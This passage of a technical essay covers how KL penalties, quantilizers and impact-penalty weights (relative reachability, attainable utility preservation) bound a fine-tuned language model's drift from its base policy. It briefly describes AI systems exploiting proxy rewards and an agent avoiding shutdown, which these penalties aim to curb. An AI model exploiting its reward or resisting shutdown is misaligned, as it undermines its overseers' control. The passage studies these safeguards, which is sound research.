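This gives a conversion that works for any continuous reward. A β of 0.01 on ranks, a quantile size of 0.01 and a sample count of 100 all cap the density ratio at 100, and in the running example all three limit the chance of harm to one in ten thousand. The general bound for bounded rewards, exp(R/β), allows a ratio of e^100 here because it also covers rewards that are nearly always at the bottom of their range, which ranks can't be.

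The designer can apply a further function f to the rank u and still calculate Z as the integral of exp(f(u)/β). With f(u) = ln u, which gives best-of-n, Z is β/(β + 1). If f is the inverse of the normal distribution function, the rewards become normal with a standard deviation of 1, and Z is exp(1/(2β²)). The formula β = 1/√(2Δ) then converts a KL budget Δ exactly for any continuous reward, but the density ratio is no longer capped.

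Matrenok and colleagues show that many of these choices converge as β shrinks. If f is smooth, strictly increasing and finite, with a positive slope at u = 1, only that slope matters in the limit. The function u² has a slope of 2 at u = 1, so it needs a coefficient of 0.02 to match 0.01 on plain ranks. In their preliminary runs, though, the logarithm did slightly worse.

### Quantile Reward Policy Optimization

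If Z is known, a model can learn a reply's density ratio at the optimum by regression, one reply at a time, because the reply's reward and Z together determine that ratio. Estimating Z from samples is infeasible when β is small. For normal rewards with σ = 1 and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that it would take about e^100 samples per prompt, which they round to 10^40, although 10^43 is closer. Direct preference optimization avoids the problem by comparing two replies, so that Z cancels. Using ranks also avoids it and doesn't require pairs.

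Their method estimates a reply's rank as the share of sampled base-model replies that score no higher. They sampled 1 to 20 of these replies per prompt. On LeetCode programming problems, the method raised the share of test cases passed by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 20.9% to 32.7%, while direct preference optimization reached 30.2%. In general chat, the method led on length-corrected win rates by 1.4 and 2.8 percentage points for Llama on two datasets. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it led by 0.4 points on one dataset and tied on the other.

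Those results support the training method, but they provide little evidence on whether β transfers between tasks, because the researchers selected β by validation for each model and dataset. Their best chat results came from β = 0.0003, which on exact ranks allows a density ratio of about 3,300 and a divergence of 7.1 nats. They warn that with such small values a model improves quickly and then deteriorates sharply, which they consider unsuitable for a model that has to do many tasks.

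Estimated ranks also make the conversion to a density-ratio cap less reliable. With 20 reference replies, about 5% of new base-model replies outscore all of them and get an estimated rank of 1. At β = 0.01, each of those replies has a target density ratio of 100. No policy can make 5% of the base distribution 100 times as likely, because their probabilities would sum to 5. The trained model therefore can't match all its targets, and the exact formulas don't predict which density ratios it will reach instead.

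Rewards with only a few values cause a different problem, because their ranks are not uniformly distributed. For a pass/fail test, a passing reply has rank 1 and a failing one has a rank equal to the failure rate, so the gap between them is the pass rate. At β = 0.1, the tilt raises a 30% pass rate to 90%, but a 1% pass rate only to 1.1%. With a continuous reward, the top 1% of replies would get nearly 10% of the probability at the same β. Matrenok and colleagues calculate a separate Z for such few-valued rewards by counting how often each value occurs. That makes the training target correct, but at the same β the tilt still favors passing replies far less on hard prompts than on easy ones.

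Ranks also become less informative once a model has improved a lot, because almost everything it writes ranks near 1. Matrenok and colleagues suggest training in rounds and updating the base distribution, which affects the total limit, as described below.

### Several steps in one episode

The probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities at each step. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the density ratio of an episode is the product of the ratios at its steps. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the KL divergence of the episode is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives this for texts of a fixed length.

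Setting q = 0.1 at each of five steps allows a density ratio of 10⁵ and a divergence of 5 × 2.30 = 11.5 nats over the episode. Quantilizing the whole episode once with q = 0.1 allows a ratio of 10 and a divergence of 2.3 nats. To keep to these lower limits when quantilizing each step separately, q has to be 0.1^(1/5), or about 0.63, at each step.

The gains in the next table assume that an episode's reward is the sum of five independent normal rewards, each with standard deviation s.

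| Policy | Largest density ratio | KL (nats) | Gain in expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 at each step | 100,000 | 11.5 | 8.8s |
| q = 0.00001, whole episode | 100,000 | 11.5 | 10.0s |
| q = 0.63 at each step | 10 | 2.3 | 3.0s |
| q = 0.1, whole episode | 10 | 2.3 | 3.9s |

Quantilizing the whole episode gains more at either cap because it is the best policy for a given largest ratio. It is harder to carry out, though, because the agent has to compare about ten complete episodes before acting. This is easy for a short text but impossible for actions in the world without a reliable simulator.

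The worst case is a harm that needs several steps, each of which looks ordinary. Suppose each of five steps has a risky option that D takes 6.3% of the time, and harm occurs only if the agent takes all five. Under D this happens once in a million episodes. If the proxy scores the risky options highest, quantilizing each step at 0.1 raises each chance to 63%, and the agent causes harm in one episode out of ten. If we instead quantilize the whole episode once at 0.1, the chance of harm is at most one in 100,000.

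If each step can do harm on its own and earlier actions don't affect later situations, the product is far too pessimistic, because the cost bound applies to each step separately. The total expected cost is then at most 10 times its value under D, however many steps there are. Most agents are somewhere between these cases, because their actions affect which situations they face later.

| Setting for the whole episode | Setting at each of T steps | What the conversion preserves |
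|---|---|---|
| q | q^(1/T) | largest density ratio and KL |
| n | n^(1/T), if that is a whole number | largest density ratio |
| Δ | Δ/T | limit on total KL |
| β | β | the policy, if rewards add up and steps don't affect each other |

The last row holds because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. The total KL divergence still grows with the number of steps, so an unchanged β allows a long episode to move further from D than a short one.

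Best-of-n can be applied to blocks of text instead of whole replies. Beirami and colleagues extend their KL bound to this blockwise method and report that the method generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and KL with an n about ten times smaller. Best-of-2 on each of ten blocks has the same density-ratio cap as best-of-1,024 on the whole reply, 1,024, but its KL bound is 1.9 nats instead of 5.9.

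### Several rounds of training

Ten successive rounds of best-of-2 on whole replies, by contrast, produce a policy whose KL from D is 5.9 nats, as shown earlier. KL adds up over the steps of an episode because each step is a new choice. Each round of training instead reweights the same choice, so the final policy concentrates on outputs that every round favoured.

Matrenok and colleagues show that, for a fixed reward, N rounds of KL-penalized training at β have the same optimal policy as one round at β/N. With normal rewards, the total divergence is N² times that of a single round. A hundred updates of 0.01 nats each, all in the same direction, move the policy 100 nats from D. Small budgets per update, like those of Abdolmaleki and colleagues, can therefore allow a very large total divergence.

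The β/N rule doesn't hold if the ranks are recalculated after each round. Two rounds at β = 0.1 with the original ranks are equivalent to one round at 0.05 and cap the density ratio at about 20. If the second round ranks replies against the updated model, the cap is about 100, because the top replies gain another factor of 10. After N rounds, the cap is about N/β with the original ranks and (1/β)^N with recalculated ranks. Recalculating the ranks keeps them informative, but a designer who wants a fixed limit has to allow for the faster growth.

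### KL per token and per response

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a reply of 500 tokens is an episode with 500 steps. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states that the reply's KL divergence is the expected sum of the next-token divergences along replies that the new policy writes. At this length, a budget of 4.61 nats per reply averages 0.009 nats per token, while 4.61 nats per *token* would allow 2,305 nats per reply. With a mild quantile size of q = 0.9 at every token, the density ratio of a reply can reach about 10²³, and keeping it below 100 requires a q of 0.991.

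The effect of β also depends on whether the training code sums the penalty over the tokens of a reply or averages it. A coefficient of β on the average is equivalent to β/500 on the total for a 500-token reply and β/50 for a 50-token one. Averaging therefore constrains longer replies less, and a model can loosen the constraint by writing more.

When reply lengths vary, converting a per-token KL divergence to a per-reply one requires knowing how the per-token figure was averaged. Suppose half of a model's replies have 100 tokens at 0.05 nats per token, and half have 1,000 tokens at 0.001 nats per token. The totals are 5 nats and 1 nat, so the average divergence is 3 nats per reply. Averaging the two per-token rates gives 0.0255, and multiplying that by the average length of 550 tokens gives 14 nats. Dividing all the nats by all the tokens gives about 0.0055, and multiplying that by 550 gives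 the correct 3 nats.

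## Reaching a chosen budget in training and checking it

The formulas that link β, Δ and expected reward describe the optimal policy, and a trained model usually falls short of it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) used only base-model samples to estimate the largest possible reward gain at each KL divergence. Best-of-n stayed close to that limit, but two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), stayed well below it at every divergence tested. A trained model can therefore reach its KL budget and still get much less reward than the formulas predict.

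A given β also does not reliably produce a given divergence. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments, they therefore chose the divergence and had the training program adjust β to reach it.

### Adjusting the coefficient during training

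After each batch, the program measures the KL divergence from D. It raises β if the divergence is above the target and lowers β if it is below. Ziegler and colleagues compute the relative error, e = (KL − Δ)/Δ, limit it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiply β by 1 + 0.1e. Suppose the target is 8 nats, as in one of their experiments, and β starts at 0.1.

| Update | Measured KL (nats) | Relative error | Error after limiting | New β |
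|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | +50% | +20% | 0.1020 |
| 2 | 9.0 | +12.5% | +12.5% | 0.1033 |
| 3 | 7.2 | −10% | −10% | 0.1022 |

No update changes β by more than 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. The earlier conversion still helps in choosing the starting value. Ziegler and colleagues rescale their learned reward to a standard deviation of 1 under the base model. If rewards on that scale are normal, a KL budget of 8 nats corresponds to β = 1/√16 = 0.25.

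The dual function, whose slope in β is Δ − KL, gives the direction of each update. Moving β against that slope gives the simpler rule of adding η(KL − Δ) to β, where η is a step size. But the right η depends on the units of reward. If every reward is divided by ten, the same η corrects errors ten times as fast relative to β and may overshoot. The relative rule behaves the same in any units. When rewards are normally distributed, each of its updates near the target removes about a fifth of the remaining error in β.

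That calculation assumes that the policy reaches its new optimum before the next update, but in practice the policy lags behind. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with an adaptive coefficient in which the policy moved so far from the original that the penalty came to dominate, and the reward fell midway through training. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) also used adaptive control, but discarded any run that finished above 20 nats because such runs tended to exploit the reward with repetitive text. An adaptive coefficient doesn't guarantee that a run will meet its budget, so the final model still needs checking.

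The same method works for a budget on expected cost. The program adds η(cost − budget) to the weight λ and keeps λ at or above zero. In the earlier example with four policies and a budget of 2, policy B earns 4 at a cost of 1 and policy C earns 10 at a cost of 4. With η = 0.05 and a starting weight of 1.97, three updates go as follows.

| Weight | Best policy | Cost | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
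| 1.97 | C | 4 | 2.07 |
| 2.07 | B | 1 | 2.02 |
| 2.02 | B | 1 | 1.97 |

The cycle then repeats. Over each cycle the average cost is exactly 2 and the average reward is 6, the best possible within the budget. But the agent never settles on a policy with a cost of 2, and a designer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets either B or C.

The idea predates its use with language models. Trust-region methods from the mid-2010s limited the KL divergence between each policy and the next. Later versions of soft actor-critic, an algorithm from 2018, adjust a temperature until the policy's entropy reaches a chosen level. With a finite set of actions, this is equivalent to setting a KL budget relative to the uniform distribution. Ziegler and colleagues applied the same kind of control to the KL divergence from a fixed language model.

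### Adjusting toward a target loss rate

A designer may care more about how often things go wrong than about KL divergence. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) adjusts a system's caution directly from its observed losses. Let s be a setting (λ in the paper) whose higher values mean bolder decisions, and let each decision's loss lie between 0 and 1. After each decision, the system adds η(ε − loss) to s, where η is the step size and ε is the target average loss. The system therefore becomes more cautious after a loss above ε and gradually bolder after losses below ε.

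The guarantee needs one assumption, that sufficiently cautious settings are safe. More precisely, there must be a value s_safe and a number of decisions K such that, whenever s stays at or below s_safe for K decisions, the average loss over them is at most ε. If s starts no lower than s_safe − η, the average loss after t decisions, for any t of at least K, is at most

ε + ((s₁ − s_safe)/η + K) / t.

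Summing the updates gives a total loss of tε + (s₁ − s_{t+1})/η, so the average loss can exceed the target ε only if s has fallen. Under the assumption, s cannot fall below s_safe − Kη. The proof needs no other assumptions about the world, so the observations may even come from an adversary.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot crossing a plaza among recorded pedestrians. A planner that ignored people reached the goal in 8.6 seconds but hit someone, and a very cautious one never arrived. The adaptive planner took 16 to 17 seconds without a collision at three of the four step sizes, but at the smallest it adapted too slowly and collided. In a stock-trading simulation, the rule kept losses within the limit even when the forecasts were worse than useless, but returns, which the theorem does not guarantee, then suffered.

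For a quantilizer, the cautious setting would be q = 1, which copies D. This doesn't quite satisfy the assumption, because the assumption has to hold for every possible run of K decisions and random draws from D can be unlucky. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024), a later paper on multi-agent control, keeps the same assumption and bound.

The method suits frequent, small losses much better than rare harm, partly because the system becomes more cautious only after it has done the harm. The permitted excess can also be large relative to a small target. Suppose (s₁ − s_safe)/η is 10 and K is 5, so the average loss after t decisions may exceed its target by up to 15/t. After 1,000 decisions, that is 1.5 percentage points, which may be acceptable for a target of 5%. With a target of one in ten thousand, the permitted excess is still as large as the target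 after 150,000 decisions.

### Estimating KL divergence from samples

Training programs estimate KL divergence using replies sampled from the new policy. Researchers commonly use three estimates, called K1, K2 and K3. As before, ρ is a reply's density ratio. The trained coding assistant from the first section, which has a true divergence of 0.433 nats, shows how the estimates differ.

| Estimate | Value for one sample | Average | Standard deviation |
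|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | ln ρ | 0.433 | 0.84 |
| K2 | (ln ρ)²/2 | 0.450 | 0.41 |
| K3 | ln ρ + 1/ρ − 1 | 0.433 | 0.50 |

K1 follows the definition, so its average is correct, but individual values vary widely and can be negative. K3 is K1 plus a term that averages zero and usually cancels some of the variation. K2 varies least here but has the wrong average, and taking more samples doesn't remove that error. For a standard error of 0.05 nats, K1 needs about 285 samples and K3 about 100.

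K3 can be much worse than K1 when the policy almost never produces the replies that D produces most of the time. For best-of-100 with continuous rewards, K1 has a standard deviation of 0.99 nats, but K3's is infinite. The added term averages zero only because of extremely rare, low-ranked replies with enormous values of 1/ρ. A thousand samples will usually include none of these replies, and the K3 average is then about 2.7 nats, while the true divergence is 3.62.

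A language model calculates the probability of every possible next token, so a program can compute each token's KL divergence exactly, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* notes. This removes the noise from sampling each token, but the preceding text is still sampled.

### Large density ratios that the sample misses

Suppose a policy copies D except that, once in a thousand replies, it writes a fixed text with a base probability of e^(−1000). Its KL divergence is about 1 nat. A batch of 256 replies has a 77% chance of not containing the text, in which case all three estimates of the divergence are almost exactly zero. A batch that contains it once gives about 3.9 nats. The average over many batches is right, but a designer who looks at one batch will probably see no sign of a problem.

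Rare harm is even harder to detect this way. If a policy raises the probability of the running example's harmful actions from one in a million to one in a thousand, their density ratio is 1,000, ten times the cap for q = 0.01. But these actions add only 0.007 nats to the KL divergence, far less than the sampling error. To be 95% confident that the chance of harm is at most one in ten thousand, a designer needs a reliable way to recognize harm and about 30,000 replies, none of them harmful.

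The coverage coefficient, which is the average density ratio, has the same problem. With normal rewards and a KL divergence of 4.61 nats, the tilted policy's average ratio is 10,000, but a typical sampled reply has a ratio of about 100. Half the average comes from replies that make up about 1 in 800 of the policy's samples.

### Gradients that enforce the wrong penalty

Even an accurate KL estimate can lead to the wrong training update. Training programs use gradients, which show how to change a model's parameters to raise or lower a quantity. The policy affects KL divergence by determining both which replies it writes and each reply's density ratio. A program that differentiates the estimate while treating the sampled replies as fixed accounts only for the effect on the density ratios.

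*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* derives the gradient that each estimator gives when it is differentiated, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same conclusions. Differentiating K1 gives zero on average, because a policy's probabilities always sum to 1. The penalty then adds noise without restraining the policy, whatever the value of β. If the divergence rose, an adaptive controller would increase β, which would only add more noise. Differentiating K3 gives the gradient of KL(D ‖ π), with the two policies swapped. Differentiating K2 gives the correct gradient, even though K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence itself.

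(Papers use "reverse KL" for both orders, so the name alone doesn't show which one a program enforces.)

The alternative is to subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number and let the reinforcement learning algorithm optimize the adjusted reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared the two placements by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems.

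| Estimate and placement | Penalty enforced on average | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1, subtracted from reward | KL(π ‖ D), as intended | stable, highest accuracy |
| K1, differentiated | none | unstable at several values of β |
| K3, subtracted from reward | distorted | partial or complete collapse |
| K3, differentiated | KL(D ‖ π) at each token | stable, lower accuracy |

The last of these is the standard choice in GRPO. At β = 0.05, the correct version beat it by an average relative margin of 6% on similar problems and 19% on science questions for Qwen, and by 16% and 4% for Llama. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* found little difference between the two gradients when an 8-billion-parameter model stayed close to D, but a large difference when the model started far away and was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper also points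 out that penalizing each token separately ignores how an early token changes the divergence of later ones.

None of these experiments measured rare harm, where swapping the policies could matter most. The policy that maximizes expected reward minus β · KL(D ‖ π) has the density ratio

ρ(a) = β / (c − r(a)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the proxy gives the running example's harmful actions a reward of 1 and all others 0, and β = 0.5. Under the intended penalty, the best policy takes harmful actions about 7 times in a million. Under the swapped penalty it takes them *half* the time. KL(D ‖ π) averages over D, which almost never takes those actions, so making them more common costs very little. Training might never find such rare actions by sampling, but if it did, the penalty would barely discourage them.

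*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports the value of the K3 estimate of KL but uses K2's gradient instead of K3's. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), language models that don't write strictly left to right trained stably only with K2. Before converting a published penalty coefficient β into a KL budget, a designer therefore has to find out which estimate the program used and where the calculation used it.

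### KL penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty does anything that early stopping does not. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using PPO with several penalty strengths, and scored the results with their gold reward model. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Every run followed the same curve of gold score against KL, and a stronger penalty only made the run level off earlier. They concluded that the penalty's effect was similar to early stopping and used no penalty in their other reinforcement learning runs.

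They also fitted formulas to the curves. The gold score was close to d(a − bd) for best-of-n and d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The best-of-n formula peaks at a KL divergence of a²/(4b²). They chose this formula using sample counts up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

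Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a designer can also convert a KL budget into a stopping time. For example, a run that reaches 100 nats after 1,000 steps passes 4.61 nats at about step 215.

Gao and colleagues warned that their result might be particularly sensitive to other training settings. PPO already discourages large moves away from a *recent* policy, which by itself slows the growth of KL. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert disagrees with the result and writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, though training may take longer to reach that divergence.

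Later experiments give mixed evidence on whether a penalty does more than determine when to stop. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) studied methods that train directly on human preferences, which did best after 30–40% of the data and then deteriorated as KL grew. The paper describes its own penalty as having an effect similar to early stopping. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared two schedules that have the same optimal policy in every round. One lowered β from round to round, and the other kept β fixed but replaced the base distribution with the latest policy. Lowering β beat keeping both β and the base fixed, and replacing the base did better still. If a penalty only determined when to stop, the two schedules should have done equally well. The researchers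 suggest that replacing the base keeps the policy in a region where the reward model is accurate.

I would treat early stopping as a good description of one PPO set-up and not as a general conversion.

### Whether training still uses a KL term

Whether training uses a KL penalty now depends on the kind of reward. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes the penalty as typical for rewards learned from human preferences. Zhao and colleagues give the usual reasons for it: stable training, fluent text and less exploitation of the reward.

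For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, the penalty is often tiny or absent. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* for dropping the fixed base distribution so that it doesn't hold the model back permanently. Their comparison runs used coefficients of 0.001 and 0.005. With pass/fail rewards and β = 0.001, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^1000, so the penalty places almost no limit on the pass rate. Drifting 100 nats from D incurs a penalty of only 0.1, equal to the reward lost by failing one more problem in ten. The coefficient still affected training. In the run with the weakest sharpening, where the reward gap divided by β was 200 instead of 2,000 or 5,000, the model learned more slowly and finished with lower accuracy.

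Without a KL term, clipping does much to limit each update. PPO and similar methods compare a token's new probability with its probability when the model generated the sample. Once that ratio leaves a narrow range, often 0.8 to 1.2, the objective gives no further reward for moving it in the same direction. Jia and colleagues note that this is not a hard bound. Even a hard bound would leave the total drift unlimited, like the per-update KL budgets described earlier. A hundred updates that each raise a token's probability by 20% would multiply it by about 80 million, if it started small enough.

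A KL term can still help when samples come from an out-of-date copy of the model, as they do in large systems that generate and train at the same time. Shah and colleagues found that such training was sometimes unstable without a KL term, and either of the two stable configurations fixed this. Other variants don't have a single β to convert. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets β separately for each training example. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the penalty by how certain the base model was, and this weighted penalty beat the standard one on addition problems.

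This evidence comes from research papers and textbooks, and the largest commercial models may be trained differently. But it still shows that a designer can't assume a KL budget exists. Although Lambert says that researchers watch KL closely during training, partly because a very large value can indicate a bug, this monitoring doesn't limit KL.

### Training a quantilizer

Repeated sampling from D gives an exact quantilizer but is slow when q is small. There is no established way to train a network to behave like a quantilizer, and one reply in a discussion of risk-averse AI hosted by Forethought, a research organization, calls this an open problem.

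The obvious approach, which Carey used, is to train a network on samples that passed the threshold. Training hardly penalizes the network for producing outputs that D never produces, so its largest density ratio can be infinite, as with a learned imitation of human behaviour. Penalizing the largest ratio directly is also difficult, because a sample seldom contains the output where it occurs.

Enforcing the cap at run time is easier, because it requires only the density ratio ρ of each sampled output. A program can draw an output from the trained policy, accept it with probability min(1, 99/ρ), and replace it with a fresh draw from D if it is rejected. For any action, accepted outputs contribute at most 99 times its probability under D, and replacements add at most 1 times that probability. The combined policy therefore has a density ratio of at most 100, regardless of how training went.

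This restores the cost bound of a 0.01-quantilizer but not its reward, which depends on how well the network learned. It also requires exact probabilities from both models for the whole output. For an agent that acts in the world, the program must check the complete plan before the first step, because it can't reject an action the agent has already taken.

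## What an impact-penalty weight multiplies

An impact weight λ multiplies a measure of change in the world, and researchers measure that change in different units. A KL coefficient depends only on the units of reward, because density ratios have no units. An impact weight usually depends on the units of impact as well, so a λ from one paper can be far too weak or too strong in another. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that λ generally has to convert between the units of reward and impact as well as set the trade-off between reward and side effects.

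### Three impact penalties

Armstrong and Levinstein give the most general formula:

U = u − μR.

Here u is the task reward, R is the impact of switching the AI on, and μ is the weight, called λ elsewhere. They suggest several versions of R. The first sorts possible worlds into cells by the values of many variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest change in any cell's probability from switching on the AI. The second takes a large set of utility functions and measures how much the expected value of any of them depends on whether the AI was on.

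A third version defines R as the smallest share of all future data that would reveal whether the AI had been on, so a larger R means the AI is harder to detect. This has the wrong sign for a penalty. An AI that transforms the world is easy to detect and gets a small R, so subtracting μR would favour conspicuous behaviour. Using 1 − R instead would fix this.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count the states that the agent can no longer reach. Let s_now be the current state, s′ the comparison state, and reach(x, s) the agent's ability to get from x to s, which is 1 if it can and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives partial credit for states that take longer to reach.) The agent receives

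reward − λ · (1/|S|) · Σ max( reach(s′, s) − reach(s_now, s), 0 ), summed over all |S| states s.

In their example, a room has two vases, each intact or broken, which makes four states. With both vases intact the agent can reach all four. After breaking one it can reach only two, so the measured impact is 2/4, or 0.5.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted auxiliary reward the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent receives

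reward − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

The numerator adds up the changes in what the agent could achieve, counting gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes *more* able to pursue most goals, and they want the penalty to discourage this. The denominator, called SCALE in the paper, normalizes this sum.

The total penalty also depends on the comparison state. This can be the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start, or, as in AUP, if it had done nothing for just the latest step. Suppose the agent breaks one of the two vases in an endless episode with a discount of 0.99. Under the latest-step comparison, the penalty is 0.5λ, applied once. Under the since-the-start comparison, the penalty is 0.5λ at every step from then on, for a discounted total of 50λ, which is a hundred times as large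 for the same λ.

### The unit of each weight

| Penalty | What it measures | Unit of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Levinstein, cells | largest change in a cell's probability | reward per unit of probability |
| Armstrong and Levinstein, utility functions | largest change in an expected utility | reward per unit of that utility |
| Relative reachability | share of all states lost | reward per whole state space lost |
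| AUP without normalization | change in attainable auxiliary reward | reward per unit of auxiliary reward |
| AUP with normalization | change as a share of attainable auxiliary reward | reward per 100% change |
| KL divergence, for comparison | average log density ratio | reward per nat |

Several of these measures have no units, but their size still depends on how the designer describes the world. The cell measure is affected most. Suppose the world is described by a single variable, equally likely to be high or low, and the AI fixes it at high. The probability of the "high" cell rises from 0.5 to 1, so R is 0.5. If the description also includes 29 unrelated variables of the same kind, there are about a billion cells, each with a probability of about one in a billion. Fixing the same variable then changes each cell's probability by about one in a billion, so R falls to that value. The weight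 would have to be about 500 million times as large to give the same penalty, and Armstrong and Levinstein recommend using millions or billions of variables. They mention that softer versions of the maximum could work, and a practical penalty would need one.

They also write that R, unlike u, has no upper limit. But a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so with the cell measure the penalty never exceeds μ. An AI that can gain more than μ in task reward will accept any impact to get it.

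Relative reachability depends on which states the designer counts. If the room's description includes 12 further states that the agent can't reach with or without the vase, breaking a vase loses 2 states of 16 instead of 2 of 4, so the designer needs four times the weight to give the same penalty. The measure also becomes less sensitive as damage accumulates. With a hundred vases, breaking the first loses half of all states, the second a quarter, and the third an eighth. The last ninety together lose less than a thousandth. Krakovna and colleagues designed the measure to distinguish breaking one vase from breaking a hundred, and it does, but the penalty for a hundred is only twice that for one.

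### Rescaling the rewards in AUP

The normalization in AUP solves part of the units problem. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and the agent could collect 10 of each if it did nothing. An action changes these values to 8 and 13. The absolute changes add up to 2 + 3 = 5, and the total under inaction is 20, so the normalized penalty is 5/20 = 0.25.

Multiplying both auxiliary rewards by 10 raises the sum of the changes to 50 and the total to 200, so the penalty is still 0.25. Adding 1 to both rewards at every step does change the penalty. At a discount of 0.99, each value rises by 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The changes still add up to 5, but the total rises to 220, so the penalty falls to about 0.023.

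| Change to the auxiliary rewards | Values under inaction | Values after the action | Normalized penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10 | 8, 13 | 0.25 |
| Multiply both by 10 | 100, 100 | 80, 130 | 0.25 |
| Multiply only the first by 10 | 100, 10 | 80, 13 | 0.21 |
| Add 1 per step to both | 110, 110 | 108, 113 | 0.023 |

In the last row the same λ is eleven times weaker, although the extra payment doesn't change which actions are best for any auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues prove that added constants leave the penalty unchanged only if the denominator is itself a penalty, such as that of a mild action. If a mild action would change the two values to 9 and 10, its penalty is 1, and the original action has a normalized penalty of 5 with or without the extra payment. The weight is then in units of reward per mild action, so the designer must choose the mild action carefully.

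The main reward has no such normalization. As with β, multiplying the reward by 10 requires multiplying λ by 10 to keep the same policy under any of the three penalties. Turner and colleagues suggest that λ loosely expresses how badly the designer thinks the reward might be misspecified. This interpretation requires a fixed reward scale, because rescaling the reward changes the λ needed without changing the designer's beliefs about misspecification.

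### How a bounded reward turns a weight into a budget

If the task reward is bounded, a weight limits impact without any need to find a shadow price. Suppose the total expected reward of every policy lies within a range of width 1, and some policy has zero impact. Write u(π) for the expected reward of a policy, I(π) for its expected impact and π₀ for the zero-impact policy. The policy π that maximizes the penalized objective scores at least as well as π₀:

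u(π) − λ · I(π) ≥ u(π₀).

Rearranging gives

I(π) ≤ (u(π) − u(π₀))/λ ≤ 1/λ.

With λ = 10, for example, the agent never accepts an expected impact above 0.1. If the reward has range R instead of 1, the limit is R/λ.

For a KL penalty, the zero-divergence option is to copy D, so the same argument gives

KL(π ‖ D) ≤ R/β.

With R = 10 and β = 2.17, the limit R/β is 4.61 nats. The earlier bound, R²/(8β²), gives 2.65 nats and is the smaller of the two whenever R/β is below 8, but it holds only for the tilted policy. The R/β limit holds for any policy that scores at least as well as D on the penalized objective, including a trained model that has improved on its starting point but falls short of the optimum.

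The impact budget depends on the reward range over the whole episode, so a reward of up to 1 per step at a discount of 0.99 has a range of 100 and allows an impact of 100/λ. If doing nothing has an impact, as it can when impact is measured against the starting state of a changing world, the limit rises by that amount. If the impact measure can't exceed 1, a λ of 1 or less guarantees no limit below that maximum.

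Like any limit on an expected value, the budget still permits rare, large impacts. At λ = 10, an action with a one in 2,000 chance of an impact of 100 has an expected impact of 0.05, so its penalty is 0.5. The agent will take the action if it raises expected reward by more than 0.5.

A budget on impact limits harm only if the impact measure tracks harm. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless gas. A large penalty weight λ stops the plant, and a small one may let the controller release the toxic waste, so no weight gives a good result.

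### Why lowering the weight gradually may not work

A designer who doesn't know the right weight might start with one so large that the AI does nothing, then reduce it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might still do nothing after a million reductions, then behave dangerously after the next one. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about any fixed step size. An agent with three policies shows that smaller steps don't always help.

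| Policy | Reward | Impact | Score at λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.19 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest | 0.3 | 2 | −0.20 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| Drastic | 1 | 5 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

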